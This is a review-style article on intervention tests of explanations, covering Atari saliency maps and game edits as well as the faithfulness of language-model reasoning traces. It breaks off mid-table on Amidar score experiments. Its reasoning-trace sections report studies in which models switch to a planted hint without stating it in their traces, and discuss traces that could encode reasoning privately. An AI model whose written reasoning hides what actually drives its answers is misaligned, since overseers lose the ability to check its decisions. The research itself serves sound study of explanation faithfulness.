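# Intervention tests of explanations, from Atari saliency maps to language-model reasoning traces

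## Saliency maps, reasoning traces and what makes an explanation faithful

Training sets the numbers inside a neural network, often millions or billions of them, and no single one represents a reason, so nobody can tell why the network gave a particular output by reading them. Researchers therefore explain a network's behaviour by other means, and then have to find out whether the explanations are true. One way is to intervene, which means deliberately changing one part of a system to see what else changes. A correct explanation should predict which changes matter.

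Researchers have run many such tests on two kinds of explanation. A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image, and in the late 2010s it was a popular way to explain programs that play Atari games. A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Both can lead readers to draw conclusions about what the network did.

### Agents and saliency maps

An agent is a trained network that chooses actions, here usually the moves in an Atari game. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, the game adds or subtracts points, and the training procedure adjusts the network to collect more points over time. Formally, the goal is to find the policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count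 for a little less.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which the agent's network received the current screen as a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels, together with a memory of earlier frames. The network produced a score for each possible action and an estimate of the reward still to come. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball is a few bright pixels, and nothing in the set-up labels them as a ball. People would like an explanation to show whether the network contains anything that corresponds to "ball", let alone to "aiming".

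A saliency map shows how much each region of the screen affects the agent's output. Greydanus and colleagues made theirs by blurring one small patch of the screen, running the network again and measuring how much the action scores changed, then repeating this for patches all over the image. A bright patch on the map means that blurring there changed the scores a lot. Someone who concludes from the map that the agent is aiming at the gap in the wall is adding an interpretation that goes well beyond this measurement.

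### Reasoning traces

A language model takes in a text and produces the next token, a word or a piece of one. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = S₍ₖ₎ ⊕ M(S₍ₖ₎), where S₍ₖ₎ is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "with this added at the end". They use the equation to emphasize that only the text carries information from one round to the next. In round 13, the model can use something it computed in round 12 only if the tokens reflect it or the model can compute it again.

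Models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, either because the prompt asks for one or because their training has led them to do so by default. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a typical short example in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the whole population that has at least four. In its trace, the model calculates 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and concludes that the answer is 7.2%, choice (D).

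The traces in that study averaged four sentences. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) worked with a small model whose traces, with thinking mode on, ran from hundreds of steps to more than a thousand. Lanham and colleagues also count each sentence as a step, while Du and colleagues count each block of text between blank lines. Percentages of steps from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

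A reasoning trace is part of the model's own input, so an experimenter who doubts it can edit it. A researcher makes a saliency map afterwards, and the agent never receives it, so deleting the map does not change how the agent plays. To test an explanation drawn from a map, an experimenter has to change the game and see whether the map and the agent's behaviour respond as the explanation predicts.

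### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers measure plausibility and report it as faithfulness.

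They invent a case to show how this can happen. A system answers questions about a text and colours the words that supposedly mattered. It colours random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the colouring than without it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. The coloured words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, yet a study that scored the explanations by how much they helped people would have rated them highly.

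They recommend that people's opinion of an explanation play no part in testing its faithfulness, since anyone who could judge this by looking would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also recommend measuring faithfulness in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find inputs for which it deviates from what the network did. Such a counterexample refutes the claim that a method is always faithful, but doesn't show whether the method is good enough for a given model and task.

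Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, further divide the faithfulness of reasoning traces into four properties. The steps should make a difference to the conclusion (causal relevance). The conclusion should rest on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor (causal dependence). The trace should disclose every critical factor (completeness), and it should reason correctly (soundness). Barez and colleagues call the four properties jointly necessary, but soundness fits poorly with the others. They grant that a model can reason badly, and an accurate record of bad reasoning would be faithful and unsound. The other three properties are closer to what experiments can test.

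### Why watching is not enough

Greydanus and colleagues had a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it had learned to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. Their saliency maps then showed that, while the ball approached, the agent's output depended on little besides its own paddle. They now thought the agent was probably carrying out a fixed series of moves that happened to work against a fully predictable opponent. Both accounts fit the recorded games, and watching more games of the same kind would not have decided between them. The second account is an interpretation of a saliency map and still needs its own test.

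A diagram of causes makes the difficulty plainer. For the game-playing agent, a simplified version of the one that Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw looks like this:

game state → pixels → network → action scores → behaviour

The game state is the program's internal record of where everything is. Many things on the screen change together because they share an earlier cause. For example, the score rises as a wall loses its bricks, so any behaviour that correlates with one will also correlate with the other, whichever the network uses. To find out which one it uses, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed.

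For a language model, the simplest diagram has two routes to the answer:

question → trace → answer

question → answer

Lanham and colleagues point out that a reasoning trace does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. Suppose one model can reach (D) from the question alone, but still writes a trace that ends in (D) before answering (D). Another model can reach (D) only by working through the trace. An observer sees both models answer (D) when their traces end in (D), so P(answer D | trace ends in D) is close to 1 for both.

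Suppose the experimenter now replaces the trace with one that ends in (B). Statisticians write this forced change as do(trace ends in B), to distinguish it from a trace that happened to end in (B). P(answer D | do(trace ends in B)) stays near 1 for the model whose answer was fixed before the trace, and falls towards 0 for the model that relied on its trace. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) states the general principle that different causal structures can produce the same observations and still respond differently to interventions. Real models presumably fall between these extremes, which is one more reason to measure faithfulness by degrees.

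It matters where an intervention is made. Blurring patches of the screen to make a saliency map is already an intervention, but Atrey and colleagues object that it changes only the pixels and produces images the game never could, so the network's response may mean little. They preferred to change the game state and let the game draw the new screen, using semantics-preserving interventions where possible, which leave the concept of interest intact. Edits to a reasoning trace raise the same worry, because a forced sentence may be one the model would never have written.

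### Influence, description and interpretation

Three questions about an explanation are easy to confuse. Does a given part of it (a region of the screen, a step in the trace) influence the output? Does the explanation describe how the network produced the output? Is the reader's interpretation of it true?

Levy and colleagues give an arithmetical example of a trace that influences the result without showing how it was computed. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program could extend this list one number at a time, reading the existing entries and writing the next, much as a language model extends its trace. The usual rule multiplies each entry by the matching entry in the reversed list and adds the products, so the sixth entry is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Each number on the list influences the result. If somebody changes the 5 to a 6 just before the program computes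 the sixth entry, it writes 44 instead. But the list records only the results, not the multiplication and addition that produced them.

A reader also cannot work out the method from the list, because a second rule yields exactly the same numbers. It multiplies the latest entry by (4n − 2)/(n + 1), where n is 5 for the sixth entry, which gives 14 × 18/6 = 42. A program that follows this rule uses only the 14. Since the 14 influences the output under both rules, detecting that influence does not identify the rule. Changing the 5 would distinguish them, since the second program would still write 42, but only an experimenter who had thought of the second rule would know what the result meant. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. Each of their tests can rule out one way for a trace to be unfaithful, but they do not know whether their list of ways is complete, and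 they have no independent record of the model's reasoning to check against.

A reader can misinterpret a trace even when it undoubtedly influences the outcome. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten from every number it reads. Its list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it reports 42 at the end. The 24 influences the outcome exactly as the 14 did before, but a reader who takes it to mean twenty-four is wrong. This thought experiment does not show that language models use private codes, but rewording a trace can test whether they do.

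Measuring a step's influence requires a baseline. Du and colleagues use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here V is the chance that the model reaches its original answer if it continues from the text s, just before the step, and Q is the same chance once the step a is in place. They estimate both from 50 fresh continuations at each point. A step can have zero advantage and still be needed. When a strong model works through a logical formula, it may reach the right result from any point in the trace, so writing down one intermediate value does not raise its chances, though a wrong value in the same place might have spoiled the answer. Deleting a step, corrupting it and sampling onward from it are different interventions, and they can give different results for the same step.

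Another kind of test leaves the trace alone and plants a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the test checks whether the trace states that the model used the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that it did in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases across 12 models. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace which leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, so hint tests bear on what a trace omits more than on whether the steps it contains contributed to the answer.

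Experiments can also test how well readers judge which steps in a reasoning trace affect what follows. Du and colleagues show two steps from one solution to a geometry problem. In both, the model writes that it may have made an error and should check. One step did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Little in the wording indicates which step had the effect. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people which of four earlier steps would change a later step if removed. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

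## How researchers read saliency maps of Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of the screen an agent's output depends on, so they needed a way to remove information from one region without adding any. They blurred the region, which turns a ball into a smudge whose exact position is hard to make out. Earlier work on image classifiers had covered regions with grey squares, but a square adds its own colour and edges. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of a grey patch that might make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant.

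### From a blurred patch to a heatmap

The method starts from the current frame I and a blurred copy of it, A. A mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, highest at the chosen point (i, j) and fading with distance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five pixels. The altered frame mixes the two images:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where M is 0.6, a pixel with brightness 1.0 and blurred value 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Far from (i, j), M is almost 0 and the frame barely changes.

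The network then runs again on the altered frame, with all earlier frames unchanged. If uₐ is the score it gave to action a on the original frame, and u′ₐ is the score on the altered one, the saliency of the point is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

Greydanus and colleagues computed this for every fifth pixel in each direction, using 256 blurred versions of an 80 by 80 frame. They then enlarged the resulting map to fit the full-size screen and showed it in blue. They made a second map, in red, by applying the same formula to the network's estimate of future reward. They call the part of the network that scores actions the actor and the part that estimates reward the critic.

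To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a Pong agent scores its three actions, up, down and stay, at 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so this agent moves up 79% of the time.

| Region blurred | New scores (up, down, stay) | Saliency | Chance of moving up |
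|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | – | 79% |
| Ball | 1.0, 1.5, −1.0 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Paddle | 3.0, −0.5, −1.0 | 1.0 | 95% |
| Displayed game score | 3.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 1.5 | 79% |
| Empty background | 1.9, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.005 | 77% |

The ball and the paddle come out equally bright because squaring discards the direction of the change, even though blurring the ball makes the agent favour moving down and blurring the paddle makes it even more likely to move up. The displayed game score is the brightest region, although blurring it has no effect on the choice of action. Blurring it raises all three action scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Comparing probabilities would have avoided this last problem, but Greydanus and colleagues found that the raw scores gave sharper maps.

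Dark regions are also ambiguous, because the blur leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames intact. If the network can compute the ball's position from that memory, the ball may be dark on the map even though the agent depends on it.

Other researchers made their maps differently. Zahavy and colleagues (2016) laid Jacobian maps over game screens in *Graying the black box*. These maps show how strongly the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) made object maps in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. They painted over one object at a time in the background colour and recorded how much the predicted reward for the chosen action rose or fell. Attention maps show the weights that a specially built network gives to different parts of the screen as it plays.

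### Kill shots, aiming and tunnels

Greydanus and colleagues studied agents that played Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout well above human baselines. They made saliency videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and noted the strategies and features that stood out.

In Pong, the researchers studied the "kill shot", the winning shot. Before the agent hit the ball, little besides the agent's own paddle was salient, which led them to regard the shot as a fixed series of moves. After the hit, saliency centred on the ball alone. They reasoned that the ball could be dark before the shot because its movements were fully predictable and needed little attention, and that it was bright afterward because neither paddle could alter the outcome any more. But the ball is just as predictable after the shot as before, so the first explanation would predict a dark ball both times. The critic may need to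 see the ball to time the coming reward. The maps are compatible with that, and also with an agent that tracks the approaching ball largely from memory.

A separate measurement gives some support to the memory interpretation. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% and found that this changed its action scores most just before the ball reached the paddle, in both Pong and Breakout. They call this result preliminary, since the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

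The researchers could not tell from watching the Space Invaders agent play whether it was aiming at individual aliens or firing at dense clusters. After seeing the maps, they concluded that it was aiming. An alien lit up in blue, the actor's colour, then the agent shot at it, and the critic's red appeared on the same alien. They took the red as anticipation of the reward. They acknowledged that the blue is somewhat hard to see, because the critic's map is also bright around an opponent that the agent has just destroyed. Both maps were often bright above the agent's ship, and the researchers suggested that the agent might use this area to check whether the ship was protected from enemy fire or whether it had a clear shot.

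In Breakout, earlier researchers had noticed that strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and remain so. Instead, a far left section of wall was fairly dark in one frame, lit up in the critic's map 20 frames later and stayed bright for the next 70. They concluded that the agent switches in and out of a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. They observed the sudden brightening, but inferred that it marks a mode and that the mode concerns tunnels. This interpretation let them keep explaining the maps in terms of tunnels after their first prediction had failed.

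Maps were more clearly useful when an agent played badly. The maps of several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents showed bright corridors and dark ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the game's reward settings, which they could do without relying on the maps. They found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

### Planted hints and student viewers

The strongest evidence for the maps comes from agents whose reliance on one part of the screen was known in advance. Greydanus and colleagues encoded an expert agent's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of every frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. An agent could do this by reading the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the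 researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels bright for the agents that had been able to use them.

This is a success because the maps revealed a dependence that behaviour concealed. But Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this is the only case in which the 2018 study verified a map, and the researchers knew where to look because they had inserted the feature themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal the artefacts to a user who did not know what they were. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.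 Some methods also flagged an artefact when the model did not rely on it.

The hint-pixel test also shows only whether a saliency map identifies the patch that the output depends on. Passing it gives little assurance that a reading such as "the agent is aiming" is correct.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed their Breakout agents to 31 students. The students first watched plain videos of one agent that used the hints and one control agent, then the same videos with saliency maps added. Each time they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

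| Choice | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent using the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 18 of the 31 students picked the right agent, up from 11 without them. With the maps, 21 also recognized that the first agent mainly used the hint pixels, and many wrote that "the green dots" had changed their minds. The improvement is large, but some of it could come from a second look, since everyone saw the plain videos first and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice.

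Studies with comparison groups found smaller benefits. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to predict its next move. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. Results varied across the ten scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, as a person might, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets. The map group also did significantly better in a second scene and significantly worse in a third.

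In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which shares two authors with the 2018 study, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 non-experts to describe how an agent made decisions in a simple strategy game. People who saw both saliency maps and bar charts of expected rewards gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The difference between everyone who saw maps and everyone who did not was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .0858). Huber and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, also report mixed results from adding maps to summaries of an agent's play.

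Anderson and colleagues told their participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison makes the idea easy to introduce, but it encourages viewers to mistake a measurement of sensitivity for a gaze.

### The survey of 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the work introducing the main types of saliency map, to see how researchers were using the maps. Eleven of the papers used them as evidence for claims about agents, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour, and they supported 3 of the claims with further experimental evidence.

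| Type of map | Claims | Offering an explanation | Backed by further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation (blurring) | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their saliency maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its moves from training. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

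Atrey and colleagues report that 7% of the claims were tested, but the share depends on how one counts. Of the 46 claims listed in their appendix, 17 come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues, so that paper strongly affects the percentage. Only 2 of the 11 papers tested at least one claim. The appendix lists all eight claims by Greydanus and colleagues, about Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, as untested.

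Atrey and colleagues were more troubled by claims that could not be tested than by claims that had not been tested, which may well be true. Their example is a caption from Zahavy and colleagues about Seaquest, a game in which the player shoots enemies and picks up divers. The screen above the caption has a bright patch on a diver, and the agent was shooting at that diver. The caption reads, "A diver is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy".

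The caption doesn't define misunderstanding or specify how the map or the agent's behavior would have differed if the agent had understood. In one of the two screens beside it, the captions describe both the diver and an enemy as noticed, and in the other they describe the diver as unnoticed. Together, the three descriptions fit almost any result. If the diver is dark, the agent has not noticed it; if the diver is bright and the agent fires, the agent has misunderstood it; if the diver is bright and the agent does not fire, the agent has noticed it. No experiment could therefore refute the claim as worded.

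The related claim that the agent treats divers as enemies could be tested. If it is true, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should leave the agent's rate of fire about the same, and removing the diver should lower it. Zahavy and colleagues also had some more definite evidence. The network's estimate of future reward did not rise when a diver was available or on board, which suggests that it had not learned what divers are worth. Their maps also suggested that agents rely on the pixels that display the score, and the researchers proposed testing this by training an agent without those pixels.

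Other claims in the list describe the agent's state of mind. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day. Yang and colleagues saw the bright region move from the cars to the on-screen counter when 13 cars remained, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". The move is measurable, but someone could cite the same frames as evidence that the agent was distracted or merely sensitive to a changing number.

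### Expectations and confirmation bias

Atrey and colleagues attribute such readings to cognitive biases. People learn a video game by sorting what they see into types of objects and working out how those objects affect each other. When they look at a saliency map, they tend to assume that a bright region corresponds to a concept inside the network, such as "ball" or "tunnel", and that the relations between bright regions correspond to behaviour such as aiming. According to the survey, researchers' expectations strongly influence whether they see such a correspondence and what they think it is.

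Confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already expects, is a slightly different fault from bringing human concepts to a map. A researcher could interpret a map in human terms and still abandon a theory that the map contradicted, as Greydanus and colleagues did when they gave up the idea that their Pong agent was luring its opponent. But human concepts supply the expectation, and a map is vague enough that it seldom contradicts one. The "tunneling mode" in Breakout shows how the two faults can combine. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make the connection explicitly in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, citing the 7% figure when they warn of "post-hoc storytelling and confirmation bias".

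The survey counted untested claims but did not measure bias, so the direct evidence of bias comes from people reading explanations of other systems. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes an example that it calls "explanation confirmation bias". While preparing a study of highlighted words in text, the researchers noticed that they judged a saliency map to be good when it marked the words they would have marked themselves, and were disappointed when it did not. A map selected this way will match its reader's expectations whether or not it is faithful.

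An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that its output can look strikingly like a saliency map and can highlight the features that seem relevant to a classifier's decision. A viewer who expects the classifier to use a bird's outline would find that outline in both the saliency map and the edge detector's output.

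*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with human participants, concludes that saliency maps are valuable for finding biases in a model. But it cites evidence that even AI experts who find one apparent problem in a few examples may stop looking for others. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw explanations of an image classifier's predictions tended to believe the predictions, even when they were wrong. The study also calls this confirmation bias, but it could equally be a general tendency to trust anything that comes with an explanation.

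Showing people more explanations does not reliably help. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants who had misread one explanation then saw two other kinds alongside it. They often took apparent agreement between the explanations as confirmation of their mistake and ignored what did not fit. Similarly, a researcher who makes a Jacobian map to check a blurring map may just read the second map the same way as the first.

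Beylier and colleagues tried to leave less room for interpretation by labelling the objects in a fixed set of Breakout screens and calculating the average share of the saliency that fell on each. About 60% fell on the bricks for agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell close to zero at points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference between the maps therefore matched a difference in behaviour that could have failed to appear. This supports the modest claim that some agents depend on how the bricks look, but it doesn't test claims about aiming or tunnels. Atrey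 and colleagues tested those more ambitious claims by changing the games themselves.

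## Changing Breakout and Amidar to test what the maps were said to show

The original Atari games are hard to alter. Their source code is not public, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator most researchers use, provides only the screen image and the console's 1,024 bits of memory, without labels showing which bits hold the ball's position. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Smith College therefore wrote Toybox, a collection of its own versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. Atrey and colleagues in the Amherst laboratory used it to test claims drawn from saliency maps.

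### Editing the game instead of the picture

Toybox games are close but not exact copies of Atari games. An experimenter can pause one at any frame, export its state, change an entry such as the position of a brick, and resume play. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) introduced the system as a way to check trained agents against stated expectations, much as programmers test software. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) compared the copies with the originals by training agents on both, with ten runs for each of three algorithms, and found similar scores and roughly the same ranking of agents in Breakout and Amidar.

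After an edit to the game state, the game draws the screen by its usual rules, so the picture always matches the state, unlike a picture with a blurred patch. The edit also lasts. If an experimenter removes a brick from the game state, the ball flies through the gap, and the experimenter can watch how the agent plays on. A brick painted out of a single frame reappears in the next, and the ball still bounces off it. This matters less for comparing single frames, and Atrey and colleagues concede that they could have produced their Breakout edits by rearranging pixels.

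An image can follow a game's rules and still be unfamiliar to the agent. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts game states into three groups by how they can be reached. On-policy states are those the agent reaches through its own play, and off-policy states are those only a different player would reach. Unreachable states follow the rules, but no sequence of moves leads to them.

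Their test game was Amidar, in which the player's character collects points by travelling along the segments of a grid while five enemies patrol it. They marked one segment as already travelled and let a fully trained agent start from there. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the board, but it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. When they filled in one to four segments, or started the character in a random place, the agent mostly stood still. The changed games were not much harder, since agents trained on them from the outset earned 77% and 90% of the ordinary reward. An agent can therefore fail in an edited state that is legal and playable, so whenever saliency or play changes after an edit, unfamiliarity is one possible cause.

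### A template for claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim based on a saliency map in the same form:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

In Breakout, the salient bricks are taken to show that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Salient bricks don't guarantee either claim, and an experiment might overturn the inference.

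The template is useful because it separates saliency, representation and behaviour, which the word "aiming" combines. Experimenters can measure saliency, which Atrey and colleagues define as the average brightness of the map in a box around the object. They can also measure behaviour, for example by recording where the ball goes. They can't measure the representation directly, so they have to use the other two to test the claim about it.

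In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) later made a similar demand of research on neural networks in general, with saliency as one of two case studies. They accept intuition as a starting point but want researchers to turn it into a clear hypothesis that a result could refute.

Atrey and colleagues base their test on the fact that a trained network no longer changes. They argue that if it contains something that corresponds to "tunnel", it should respond in much the same way to a tunnel in any position, so moving the tunnel should move the bright patch with it. This assumes that the network treats all tunnels alike, which is part of what people mean when they say that an agent has learned about tunnels. But a network could also contain something that corresponds to "gap at the upper left" and nothing more general.

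For such a test, it matters what else an edit changes. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention:

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Blurring a patch of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Unchanged | Mirroring the scene left to right |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player's character somewhere else |

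The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling. It describes an intervention that is meant to change only one variable but also changes others.

Whether an edit preserves a concept depends on which concept the claim is about. Sliding the wall of bricks sideways preserves "there is a tunnel", but not "there is a tunnel in the path of the ball". An experimenter therefore has to specify the concept before classifying the edit.

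Atrey and colleagues relied on their own judgement for this, but a later project shows how to get some outside evidence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) offer more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, made by overwriting the original games' memory while they run. About 130 people played 15 of the games before and after a change. Scores rose in 13 of them, which suggests that those changes left the task at least as easy for a human. This does not prove that an edit preserved a particular concept, but a large drop in human scores would have been a warning.

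### A tunnel on the other side

Atrey and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million steps using A2C with standard settings. A2C is an algorithm that trains a network to score actions and estimate future reward at the same time. They then watched episodes with saliency maps laid over them and noted behaviours that were unusual, interesting or popular in the literature. They formed three hypotheses from these observations, and the best known was about tunnels.

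The experiment began with a frame in which the saliency map highlighted a tunnel in the wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues mirrored only the bricks in one edit. In another, they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which kept the tunnel in the same relation to the ball and paddle. They also shifted the wall left and right by various numbers of pixels, first alone and then with the ball and paddle moved to the far left.

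The bright patch did not follow the tunnel, although it should have if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and neither mirrored scene reproduced the original pattern. The tunnel's position on the screen also affected saliency, and Atrey and colleagues conclude that neither the presence of a tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle can account for the brightness in the original frame.

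The fully mirrored scene is the most convincing of these edits, because a person who understands tunnels would recognize it as the same situation in reverse. The shifted walls are weaker evidence, because moving bricks even a few pixels can put them where they never appear in the ordinary game.

Atrey and colleagues judged the change by looking at the maps and gave no figure for its size. They also did not report where the agent then hit the ball, so they tested the link between bricks and saliency but not the behaviour described in the hypothesis.

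Foley and colleagues had tested that behaviour in other agents. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit. They ran 30 trials per brick, and in each the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes' play to hit it. An agent that exploits tunnels should finish any of them quickly, but the median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. An agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right of the screen, and one trained for 50 million steps tended to send it to the centre column, whatever the board looked like. Foley and colleagues call the idea that their agent opens tunnels in general "completely unsupported".

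They had trained these agents with PPO, a different algorithm, so the A2C agent may not have had the same habit. But the result shows how the map in the original frame could have been correct. If an agent regularly sends the ball to one part of the wall, its output may depend heavily on the bricks there and much less on those on the other side. A map that is bright at a tunnel in the favoured place and dim at that tunnel's mirror image would then be accurate, but the human claim that the agent aims at tunnels would be false.

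Nikulin and colleagues, whose work is among the 11 papers in the survey of saliency claims, had already speculated that one of their own agents had no concept of digging a tunnel and simply struck wherever it had managed to strike before. Even this more modest explanation would overstate what the PPO agents were doing, because where they sent the ball did not depend on where the gap was.

### The displayed score

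In Amidar, the character that the agent controls is almost always salient, as expected. Atrey and colleagues were more surprised that the displayed score was often just as salient. One possible explanation was that the agent had learned to associate a rising score with reward. Another was that it used the score to look up its next move. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same score at the same moment, and an agent could in principle have learned which move goes with which score. They combined these ideas into the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to guide its path across the board, and therefore follows similar paths in every game.

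They then changed the score in four ways and compared the first 1,000 time steps with those of an unaltered game, averaging over 50 samples. At each time step they recorded the reward and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score.

All the manipulations reduced the reward, some more than others, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score over time was nearly the same as in the unaltered game. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the same saliency is compatible with quite different play.

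They also checked whether changes in reward went together with changes in saliency. At each time step they measured how much each differed from the original game, then computed the correlation coefficient r between the differences, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 when the relationship is perfectly linear. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong by chance if the quantities were actually uncorrelated, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

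| Manipulation of the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | r = 0.274, p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | r = −0.10, p = 0.002 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | r = 0.142, p = 7 × 10⁻⁶ | r = −0.02, p = 0.49 |
| Fixed throughout at a number from 0 to 200 | r = 0.041, p = 0.20 | r = −0.02, p = 0.44 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | r = 0.119, p = 0.00015 | r = −0.09, p = 0.007 |

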